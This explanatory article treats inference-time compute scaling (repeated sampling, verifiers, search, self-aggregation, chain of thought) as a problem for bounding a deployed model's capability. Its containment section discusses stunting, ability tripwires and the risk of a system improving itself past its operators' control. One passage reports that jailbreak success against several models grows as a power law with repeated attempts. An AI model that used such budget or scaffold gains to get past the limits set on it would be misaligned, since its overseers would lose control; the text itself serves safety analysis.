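# Inference-time compute scaling and the limits on a deployed model's capability

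## What is inference-time compute, and what would it mean to bound a model?

Inference-time compute, which many researchers call test-time compute, is the computation used to run a trained language model on a task. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers during training, mostly by making the network predict huge quantities of text and then by rewarding it for good answers. During inference, a user supplies a prompt and the network produces a reply one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word. The parameters normally stay fixed during inference, but the amount of computation can vary enormously. The same model often solves harder problems when it computes for longer before answering, and since 2024 developers have designed their leading products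 to take advantage of this.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), likens training to the years an employee spends acquiring skills, and inference to the time the employee then gets for each job. A developer pays for training once, and every later task benefits. Inference adds a cost to each task, and Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this cost can be adjusted to the task, so a user might spend a thousand times the usual amount on one deep mathematical problem and the usual amount on everything else. The amount of training that went into a model is therefore settled when the developer releases it, but the amount of inference is still open. Anyone who wants to promise that a deployed model will stay below some level of capability has to account for how much inference it might be given.

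### From tokens to FLOP and money

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, because the network multiplies each parameter it uses by some number and adds the result to a running sum.

The word "active" matters because many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. In a design called a mixture of experts, each layer holds several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with 47 billion parameters. Its router picks two of eight experts, so each token uses only about 13 billion parameters. The operator still needs enough memory for all 47 billion, but the model does only as much arithmetic per token as a 13-billion-parameter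 model.

A larger model from 2026 shows how a token budget converts into FLOP and dollars. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. At two FLOP per active parameter, each token takes 2.08 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so a budget of one million output tokens takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At launch, those million output tokens cost $15, and a million input tokens cost $3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. The Decoder put the cost of a typical task at around $0.94, which would buy at most 63,000 output tokens.

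Suppose the model also has to read two million tokens of documents. That adds $6 to the bill and, by the same rule, about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, since the network must process the tokens it reads as well as those it writes. The reading takes twice as much arithmetic as the writing but costs less than half as much. So even for one model on one price list, a run can be within a cap in dollars but over a cap in FLOP, or the reverse. The two-FLOP rule is also only approximate, because it leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which the network relates each token to earlier ones. In standard designs, that work grows with the length of the text.

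These amounts are tiny compared with the compute used in training. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold for the most closely regulated models, uses as much compute as roughly 48 trillion K3 tokens.

### Ways of spending more

With a larger compute budget, a model can answer the same question many times, and some procedure then picks one of the answers. It can also reason for longer, writing out more intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. A larger budget also allows more search, in which the system scores unfinished lines of reasoning, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. It allows longer agent work too, in which the model uses tools, reads the results and continues. The model does this inside a scaffold, which is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and coordinates its calls.

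In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) represent inference-time computation as a tree whose branches are the possible continuations of a text. Computation can be used on a single path, on a set of finished paths, or on judging incomplete ones. They object to studies that group these methods under a single "budget" number, because the methods fail in different ways and two systems may use the same number of tokens for quite different things.

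The broadest division is between serial scaling, which uses the compute on one long attempt, and parallel scaling, which divides it among many separate ones. In a serial attempt, each step can build on the last, so the model can notice and repair a mistake. But the repair happens within the same line of reasoning, where a bad assumption near the start may affect everything after it. Serial scaling is also slow, since each token has to wait for the ones before it. Parallel attempts can run at the same time and finish about as fast as a single one, but they can't build on each other's results, and a final step has to choose among them.

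Noam Brown of OpenAI says in *RL for LLMs*, a set of 2026 lecture slides, that parallel methods have lower latency than serial ones but use compute less efficiently. He also describes how much longer models now work serially. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked for seconds and its successor, o3, for minutes. The system that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and scaffolds now keep models going for days or weeks. To some extent, how much a model thinks is now an ordinary product setting. Kimi (2026) launched K3 with "thinking effort" at its maximum by default and promised low- and high-effort modes later.

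### Reading a chart with a logarithmic axis

Most evidence about inference-time compute comes as a capability curve, which plots performance against compute budget, nearly always with the budget on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1 on 12 September 2024, made the format familiar with a two-panel chart. Both panels show o1's accuracy on the AIME, a hard fifteen-question mathematics exam for American high-school students, with one attempt per question. The left panel plots accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good answers, and the right panel plots it against the compute used at inference. Accuracy rises steadily in both.

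On a logarithmic axis, each equal step to the right multiplies the quantity by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart therefore means

score = a + b × log₁₀(budget),

where b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in budget. Take an invented system that scores 20% at ten cents a task and gains 20 points per tenfold increase. It reaches 40% at $1, 60% at $10 and 80% at $100. On the chart these are three equal steps. In money, the first costs 90 cents more and the last costs $90 more.

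Ord complains that many readers saw the steady climb in OpenAI's chart but missed that the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so constant progress requires exponentially growing compute. OpenAI also left the numbers off that axis, so outsiders cannot work out b.

In the text of its announcement, OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 exams with one attempt per problem, and 83% when it took the most common answer among 64 attempts. Going from one attempt to 64 is six doublings, so each doubling added an average of 1.5 points. OpenAI also reported 93% from 1,000 attempts, but there a learned scoring function picked the answer. The last ten points therefore reflect both a different selection method and about 16 times as many attempts, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

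No such line can stay straight for ever, if only because a test stops at 100%. Zoomed out, the typical curve is an S, fairly straight between about 20% and 80% and flat at both ends. The flat part at the top is a plateau, where more budget brings little or no gain, and some methods reach theirs well below a perfect score. This gives several ways for a new system to be better than an old one:

- Its curve may lie further to the left, so that the same score costs a constant fraction of what it did.
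- Its curve may be steeper, so that each tenfold increase buys more. Ord's example from older AI is alpha-beta pruning, a way for a game-playing program to skip moves that cannot matter, which halves the exponent in the cost of search and so doubles the slope.
- Its plateau may be higher, which puts scores within reach that no budget could buy before.

Telling these apart requires measurements at overlapping budgets, which published charts have not always included. When OpenAI presented o3 at the end of 2024, its high-compute version scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, while o1's best score was 32%. But that version of o3 used more than a thousand times the compute of o1's cheapest setting, at roughly $3,000 a puzzle, and OpenAI had also tuned it for the benchmark. The chart didn't show both models at any one budget. Forethought's essay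 still concludes that o3 is the better system for the money, but on weaker evidence than the headline scores suggested.

### What a bound claims

If performance depends on the budget and on the procedure that uses it, then the question "how capable is this model?" is incomplete unless it specifies both. We can write C(model, budget, scaffold) for the capability a model shows when it is allowed a given budget and run through a given scaffold. Hariri and colleagues similarly insist that the thing being evaluated is the whole inference system, including its prompt, its verifier (whatever judges an attempt correct), its stopping rule and its budget.

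A bound is then the claim that C stays below a stated level for *every* budget and scaffold the system can obtain. In symbols, for a model M and a level L,

C(M, B, S) < L for all obtainable B and S.

An evaluation measures C at one or a few budgets, with one or a few scaffolds. A bound must hold for every combination of budget and scaffold that someone could feasibly use, so a single combination that reaches L refutes it. In the invented example above, a tester who spends $1 a task records 40%. A bound at 50% then holds only if nobody can spend more than about $3.20 on a task. The gap between testers and others can be far wider. Brown says that safety evaluations typically run on less than $100, while a state could easily put $10 million into inference, a hundred thousand times as much.

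Whether a bound holds therefore depends largely on what counts as "obtainable". A customer can buy more tokens, and a thief who has copied the parameters can run them on any available hardware. The system may also be able to write itself a better scaffold. A bound can still hold if the model's curves level off below L under every scaffold, because the size of the budget then stops mattering. Otherwise, somebody has to restrict which budgets and scaffolds are obtainable.

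More inference-time compute does not always improve results. Hariri and colleagues note that a capability curve may fall as well as rise, for instance when a larger budget produces more bad answers that a flawed scoring function rates too highly. Such a fall does not lower the bound on a model's capability, because someone with a large budget can use less of it. The bound therefore depends on the best result at any budget up to the limit, which can never go down as the limit goes up.

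The definition leaves open what C measures. Most published curves show an average score over a set of tasks, but a person worried about a dangerous capability usually cares about the hardest task the system can do at all. An average can hide this in either direction. If extra budget moves the score on a hundred-task test from 90 to 91, the gain looks negligible, yet the newly solved task may be the one the developer feared. An average can also rise a good deal while the range of tasks the system can solve hardly grows. Much of o1's nine-point gain from voting is probably of this sort, because a vote returns the answer a model gives most often, which mainly improves reliability on problems where the right answer was already the most common one. By contrast, using a scoring function to pick among a thousand attempts can in principle select a right answer that turned up only once.

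### Containment and stunting

Containment means restricting what a system can access, how much compute it can use and what it can change while it runs, so that its capability and effects stay within set limits. In the notation above, the limit on compute caps the budget, and the limits on access and changes narrow the range of scaffolds.

The idea of limiting a confined AI system's resources is older than today's language models. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but still potentially dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called rationing a system's resources "stunting" and listed it alongside boxing, which limits a system's contact with the outside world. John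 Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives slow hardware, less memory and a narrower range of data as possible forms of stunting.

Slow hardware is the closest of these to a limit on inference, but it caps only the rate of computation. A machine thirty times slower still does a day's computation in a month. An inference budget caps the total amount of computation, however long the system runs.

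Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting an AI. Too much stunting makes it just another piece of dumb software, while too little may let it overcome its handicaps. An operator who limits inference compute needs a budget large enough for the wanted tasks but too small for the feared ones, and such a budget may not exist. It would be easier to find if the feared tasks reliably needed more compute. *Superintelligence 13*, a 2014 guide for an online reading group, raises the related question of whether the right degree of stunting is easier or harder to find when an AI has many capabilities at different levels.

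The same chapter proposes "ability tripwires", which are regular tests that trigger a shutdown if the system comes close to some threshold or improves too fast. The tests would catch an operator's misjudgement only if they allowed the system as much inference and as good a scaffold as it could get in use. The reading guide reports that Bostrom worried about how much to stunt a system, because one useful enough to be worth running might also be able to improve itself out of its operators' control. A fixed budget does not rule that out, because it holds only one of the three arguments of C constant.

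## How much do more samples and search improve results?

The simplest way to use a larger budget is to run a model on the same task again and again. Suppose the model succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a probability p of success and p is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand give more than 99.9%. In general, when p is small, 1/p attempts give a chance of about 63%, and three times as many give about 95%. If p is one in a million, a thousand attempts give only about a 0.1% chance.

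Averaging this probability over all tasks in a benchmark gives the coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on mathematics and programming problems with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. All attempts at a problem used the same prompt, so they differed only through the randomness in how the model picks tokens.

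Weak models gained the most. Gemma-2B, with two billion parameters, went from solving 0.02% of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests to solving 7.1%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from open-source projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time resolved 43% in a single attempt. Repeated attempts with a weaker model could also cost less. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o resolved 24% for $39.

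More samples did not help every model. The Pythia family, eight small models with little training on code, solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts. The chance of success on each attempt, p, can be so small that no practical number of attempts makes a difference, even though any model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write the right program.

### Why a benchmark improves more slowly than a task

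For a single task, each further attempt multiplies the remaining chance of failure by the same factor, 1 − p. That is exponential decay, and it is fast. The benchmark curves in *Large Language Monkeys* rose much more slowly. They roughly followed a power law,

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. Once coverage is high, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of tasks still unsolved. A tenfold increase in attempts then divides that share by a constant, 10^b.

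Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They checked 128 mathematics problems individually and found the expected exponential on each. The slow curve appears only in the average, because tasks in a benchmark vary widely in difficulty.

In a hypothetical benchmark, four equal groups of tasks have success rates per attempt of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Coverage is then 19% with ten attempts, 43% with a hundred, 68% with a thousand and 91% with ten thousand. Each tenfold increase adds about 24 points, because it solves nearly all the remaining tasks in one group and many in the next. Coverage is therefore close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, even though each task's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

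The exact shape depends on how many very hard tasks there are. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). If the density of tasks near p = 0 is C × p^(b−1), the unsolved share after many attempts is

∫ e^(−kp) × C p^(b−1) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a number once b is fixed. That is the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average implies this pile-up of tasks near zero. Take the case where every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Then b = 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1), so nine attempts leave 10% of the tasks and 99 attempts leave 1%. If all the tasks had p = 50% instead, the first-attempt score would be the same, but nine attempts would leave only 0.2%.

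Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse, behave in the same way. With repeated attempts, the success rate against Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models followed power laws. Against Llama 3 8B, it rose faster than any power law. The theory predicts this because every harmful prompt in the set succeeded within the sampling budget, so there were no especially difficult prompts to slow the rise in the average.

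A bound on capability depends on this tail of hard tasks. A tester who makes ten attempts at each task will usually record no successes on a task with p = 0.1%, the same result as for a task the model can never do. With 10,000 attempts, the model will almost certainly solve the first task at least once. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the measured success rates to forecast the curve from far fewer attempts, but the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

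### Finding an answer and recognising it

Coverage counts a task as solved if any of the sampled answers is correct, but a user normally wants one answer, so a person or program has to choose among them. When Brown and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tested three common ways of selecting a final answer. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

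Part of that gap may come from lucky guesses, because the test checks only the final answer. On the AIME exam, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random-number generator with 10,000 attempts would almost always hit the right one. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led to correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and judged over 90% of them valid, so guessing explains little of the coverage there. They did no such check on MATH, where Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% to 57%. Luck probably contributed to that increase.

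Majority voting, the simplest selection method, returns the most common answer. As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its underlying probability, so the vote ends up right only if the right answer is the model's most likely one. If a model reaches the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, voting over enough attempts will almost always return the right answer. If one wrong answer instead comes up 40% of the time, voting will tend to return that answer, and more attempts will make this more certain.

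Google's 2022 mathematics model, Minerva, is an early example of improvement from more samples. According to Noam Brown, it scored 33.6% on MATH with one attempt and 50.3% with majority voting, but the gain flattened out before 100 samples. Voting also requires that different samples can produce the same answer, so it does not work for programs or essays.

A learned verifier, often called a reward model, is a second network trained to predict whether a solution is right. It can in principle do better than voting because it can pick out a right answer that appears only once. The system either returns the highest-scoring solution (best-of-N) or uses the scores to weight a vote. But each extra sample is another chance for a wrong answer to get an undeservedly high score, and choosing the highest score favours these errors. In the MATH experiment, results with the reward model stopped improving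 at around 100 samples, as they did with voting.

Judging candidates also uses compute. Hariri and colleagues budget calls to the judge separately, because methods that compare every pair of candidates need comparisons that grow with the square of the number of candidates. A thousand candidates make about half a million pairs.

The third possibility is an exact checker. Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, includes a small program that verifies every logical step of a proof. With such a checker, a model needs only one right answer among its attempts, so performance equals coverage. On proofs in Lean, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more problems with many attempts than GPT-4o, a much stronger model, solved with one.

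How answers are selected can greatly change a test's result. With the same model and the same 10,000 attempts, a tester who selects by vote would report a plateau near 41%, while someone who could recognise right answers might get close to 98%. Some dangerous tasks have a built-in way to check answers. Attack software either gives access to the target system or it doesn't, and an attacker with a copy of the target can try thousands of versions. Thousands of candidates are much less useful when each trial takes weeks in a laboratory.

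### What a verifier's mistakes cost

Checks such as unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, fall between a learned verifier and an exact one. They are useful but incomplete, and even a small error rate can put a hard limit on the improvement from more samples.

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are right, and the verifier passes every right attempt and also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and pass. Of the 9,900 wrong ones, 99 pass too. An accepted answer is therefore right about half the time. In symbols, with f for the share of wrong attempts that pass,

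P(right, given accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

This formula does not include the number of attempts. If the system stops at the first answer that passes, a bigger budget makes it more likely that some answer passes, but does not make a passing answer more likely to be right. This system delivers a right answer about 44% of the time with a budget of a hundred attempts, and about 50% of the time with an unlimited budget. With an exact checker, those figures would be 63% and 100%.

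Accepted answers are less reliable on harder tasks. If only 0.1% of attempts are right, the same verifier's accepted answers are right 9% of the time, and at 0.01% they are right 1% of the time. Reliability depends on the verifier's error rate relative to the model's success rate. For accepted answers to be 99% reliable when 1% of attempts are right, the verifier can accept only about one in ten thousand wrong attempts. Spending compute on a second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, but rerunning the same unit tests does not help.

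*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit on two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The researchers accepted any program that passed the original unit tests, then judged it by a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers, and the original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers. Several weaker models could not reach GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

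Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave a right program a value of 1 and tried various penalties for a wrong one that passes. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computation was free. If the penalty is high enough, it is best not to try at all. The reason is again the mix of tasks. The easy ones pass within a few attempts, which leaves the hard ones, on which a pass is more likely to be false. False passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama family, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

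Verifiers can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct, and some of these solutions failed on 35 of 122 problems. The main effect of such rejections is that more attempts are needed. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems have tests that can give different results when rerun on the same program, though their results were similar without these problems.

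The limit from false passes applies to a system that must return one answer without further help. It protects less well against a person who can inspect ten accepted candidates, or an attacker who loses nothing by trying a wrong answer. If half of the accepted answers are right, ten independent ones would almost certainly include a right one.

### Searching over partial solutions

Repeated sampling wastes a lot of work because solutions are checked only at the end, so the model keeps writing after an early mistake has ruined the attempt. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. On average, one complete attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so the model writes about 10,000 steps for each success. If a perfect checker could test each step as it was written, the model would need about two tries per step, or 20 steps in all. Search is meant to reduce the wasted work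 in this way, but how much it does so in a real system depends on how well the system can judge an unfinished solution.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested this on MATH with PaLM 2-S*, a Google model. Their main search method was beam search, which works as follows with a budget of 16 and a width of 4:

1. The model proposes 16 possible first steps.
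2. A verifier scores each of them.
3. The system keeps the best four and drops the rest.
4. From each of the four, the model proposes four possible next steps, which makes 16 again.
5. Scoring, pruning and expanding continue until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed. A vote weighted by the verifier's scores then picks the answer.

The verifier here is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. To train it, Snell and colleagues had the model continue from many intermediate steps and recorded how often it reached the right answer. A verifier trained on existing human judgements of GPT-4's solutions had worked badly, since even plain best-of-N found wrong answers that it scored highly. They suspected this was because PaLM's solutions differed too much from GPT-4's.

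At small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. At larger budgets, up to 256 samples, its advantage shrank and often reversed. A more elaborate search method, which looked a few steps ahead before scoring, generally did worst for the same budget. Stronger search was more likely to produce solutions that the verifier overrated, such as those padded with repetitive steps or only one or two steps long.

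Difficulty explained much of the pattern. The researchers sorted the questions into five levels by how often the model solved them. On the two easiest levels, more beam search made results worse. On the third and fourth, it consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest level, no method made much progress. Difficulty also mattered when a specially trained model revised its own answers. Spending the whole budget on one series of revisions worked best for easy questions, while a mixture of separate attempts and revisions worked best for harder ones. The model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones during revision, so the system needed a selection step here too.

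Snell and colleagues found that choosing the best strategy for each level of difficulty roughly matched the accuracy of best-of-N with up to four times less compute, for example 16 samples instead of 64. However, they estimated the difficulty of each question from 2,048 samples, eight times their largest search budget, and did not count that compute. To achieve the fourfold saving in practice, a system would need to estimate difficulty with little compute.

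A later study, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), also found that the best strategy depends heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. With well-chosen strategies, a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. However, the one billion parameters exclude the verifier, which is also a trained network and contributes its own knowledge.

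### What search adds in Go and in formal proof

Search has improved results most in domains where a computer can calculate the exact outcome of each step. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Given a position, its network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program can play the most probable move immediately or search first.

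The search builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree, at each point choosing the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average evaluation of the positions already reached through that move. The other is a bonus that is large for moves the network rates as promising and shrinks with each visit. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages along the path. Moves that look good receive more simulations, but neglected ones are still tried occasionally. At the end, the program generally chooses the move it has visited most.

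The network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with search and five seconds per move. Elo measures playing strength, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. By the usual formula, a lead of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to one, though this applies the formula to an extremely large gap. Without search, the network was slightly weaker than the program that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated at 3,144. With search, the same network was far stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, which was rated at 3,739.

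Five seconds of computation per move raised the system from roughly professional play to play far beyond any human, so a cap on computation time would have been a very effective limit on it. But Go is unusually well suited to search. The rules fix the legal moves and their consequences, so the program can determine exactly what position a move produces. The network had also learned to evaluate positions from 29 million games of self-play that used the same kind of search.

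*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in formal mathematics, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean. A network with three billion parameters reads the current state of a proof, proposes commands, and estimates how many steps remain. Lean executes each command and returns either an error or a new state. If a command splits the goal into several parts, the program has to prove them all, and it scores the state by the branch with the most steps remaining. Lean then checks the whole proof and rejects it if it is false, whereas unit tests can miss errors in a program.

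The program improved gradually with more search. Increasing search time from two minutes to twelve hours on one TPU, Google's chip for neural networks, raised the share of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems it solved from 33.2% to 43.7%, and the share of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates from 27.9% to 39.4%. Twelve hours is 360 times as long as two minutes, so each tenfold increase added four to five points on average. Letting the network also learn from variants of the problem while working on it added about 15 more points, but took tens to hundreds of TPU-days per problem.

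Exact checking also helped with informal guesses. Some problems at the 2024 Olympiad required an answer as well as a proof. For these, the team had a Gemini model generate hundreds of candidate answers, which made it more likely that the correct one was among them. AlphaProof then quickly disproved most of the wrong ones, with Lean checking the disproofs.

### Letting a model combine its own attempts

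Most tasks have no proof checker. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain et al., 2025) describes a method that uses only the model itself. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem. The scaffold then draws four at random, shows them to the model with the question, and asks for an improved solution. It does this 16 times with different draws to produce a new set of 16. After ten rounds, the scaffold picks one solution at random as the answer. A failed attempt can still help, because it may contain a correct intermediate step that the model can reuse.

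Venkatraman and colleagues compared this method with others on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an openly available model with four billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. AIME-25 and HMMT-25 are mathematics competitions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and SuperGPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

| Method | AIME-25 | HMMT-25 | LiveCodeBench-v6 | SuperGPQA |
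|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Repeated revision of one solution | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| Majority voting | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 48.2 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

Majority voting and self-aggregation each used 160 generations per problem, but their budgets were not quite equal because the aggregating model also has to read four earlier solutions each time. Revision had only ten generations. Self-aggregation beat voting by one or two problems out of 30 on AIME-25, so its lead of nearly four out of 30 on HMMT-25 is better evidence. Voting was slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions.

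Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the set, limited the gains. On the mathematics problems, with sets of 16 solutions, coverage stayed about the same from round to round while the share of correct solutions in the set rose towards it, so aggregation mostly spread correct answers that the model had already found. A larger set raised the limit but needed more rounds to reach it. After ordinary reinforcement learning on single solutions, the model did worse with aggregation in four of five tests than it had before that training. Training it to aggregate usually reversed the loss.

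With this method, the four-billion-parameter model performed about as well as o3-mini (high), a larger OpenAI reasoning model at its highest effort setting. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* as evidence that inference can narrow the gap between leading models and weaker ones that anyone can download. This worries them because developers have less control over a downloaded model, and regulation aimed at the most heavily trained models may not cover it.

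The comparison gave the small model 160 generations and the larger one a single attempt. The method also helps stronger models. It raised Gemini 3 Flash from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, above Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at about a tenth of the price. So the result does not show that small models catch up when everyone uses the same scaffold. But a better scaffold could still bring a small model to a fixed danger level, since that level does not rise as the leading models improve. The Qwen model solved 44% of the AIME problems in one attempt, and a new scaffold raised that to 73% without changing its parameters.

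## How much does longer reasoning improve results?

A model can use its inference compute to generate one long chain of thought instead of many separate answers. The longer chain lets the network do more steps of computation in sequence, which it can't do by sampling more answers.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once but needs the output of the layer below it. A network with 60 layers can therefore run at most 60 layers in sequence before it produces its next token, however hard the question is. That token is then added to the input, and the next pass starts again at the bottom layer. After 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest possible sequence of dependent steps is 600,000 layers.

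Suppose a prompt lists a thousand shuffles of five cups and asks for the final order. To answer immediately, the model has to combine all the shuffles in a single pass. If it writes down the order after each shuffle, it only has to do one easy step at a time.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers of various depths on four synthetic tasks. Three of these, including one much like the cup problem and one that squares a number repeatedly, probably have no fast parallel solution. On these three, transformers needed only a few layers to succeed with a chain of thought, but without one they needed many layers or failed altogether. The fourth task, a form of addition, is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest version.

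Theorists have also worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it may write. The table summarises the results for an input of n tokens, which *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) either proved or took from earlier work.

| Steps written before the answer | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve however long the input is |
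| About log n | Slightly more at most; finding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links probably stays out of reach |
| Proportional to n | Also anything that amounts to tracking which of a fixed number of states a system is in, such as the order of the cups |
| Polynomial in n (n², n³ and so on) | Exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

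Some differences between rows depend on conjectures that most theorists believe but nobody has proved. Li and colleagues add that T written steps are enough to compute any logical circuit with T gates. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that with no limit on the number of written steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

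Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a transformer writing t steps on an input of length n can do no more than a Turing machine can in t² + n² steps. Capping the length of the chain therefore limits computation, but only loosely, since a million written steps could in principle match a trillion machine steps. The positive results show that for each problem, some transformer exists that solves it, but not that training will find it. The theory explains why longer reasoning can help but not how much it helps a particular model.

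A model can also gain serial steps without writing tokens. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so a cap on written tokens would not account for the extra loops. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such loops can reproduce, in the same number of steps, any deterministic computation that a chain of thought performs. According to the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), Thinking Machines released a looped model with openly available parameters, Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026.

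### Teaching a model to use a long chain

A model that has only learned to predict text tends to make poor use of thousands of tokens of reasoning. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that reinforcement learning can teach this skill without any human examples of long reasoning. Its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero started as a pure text predictor and went through 10,400 training steps, each of which worked like this:

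1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions in areas such as mathematics and programming.
2. A program rewards each answer for a correct final result and for keeping to the required format.
3. For each question, the training code takes the reward of every answer, subtracts the average of the 16 and divides by their standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the parameters so that answers with positive scores become more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

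If four of the 16 answers are right and all keep to the format, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all match the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on the model already finding correct solutions occasionally.

During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, even though nothing in the reward favoured long answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to check its own results and try alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

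Length and accuracy could have risen together without one causing the other, since training may also have improved the reasoning at any given length. Better evidence comes from step 8,200 of the run, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Both length and accuracy jumped, so the old limit had apparently been holding the model back.

### How much of the gain comes from length

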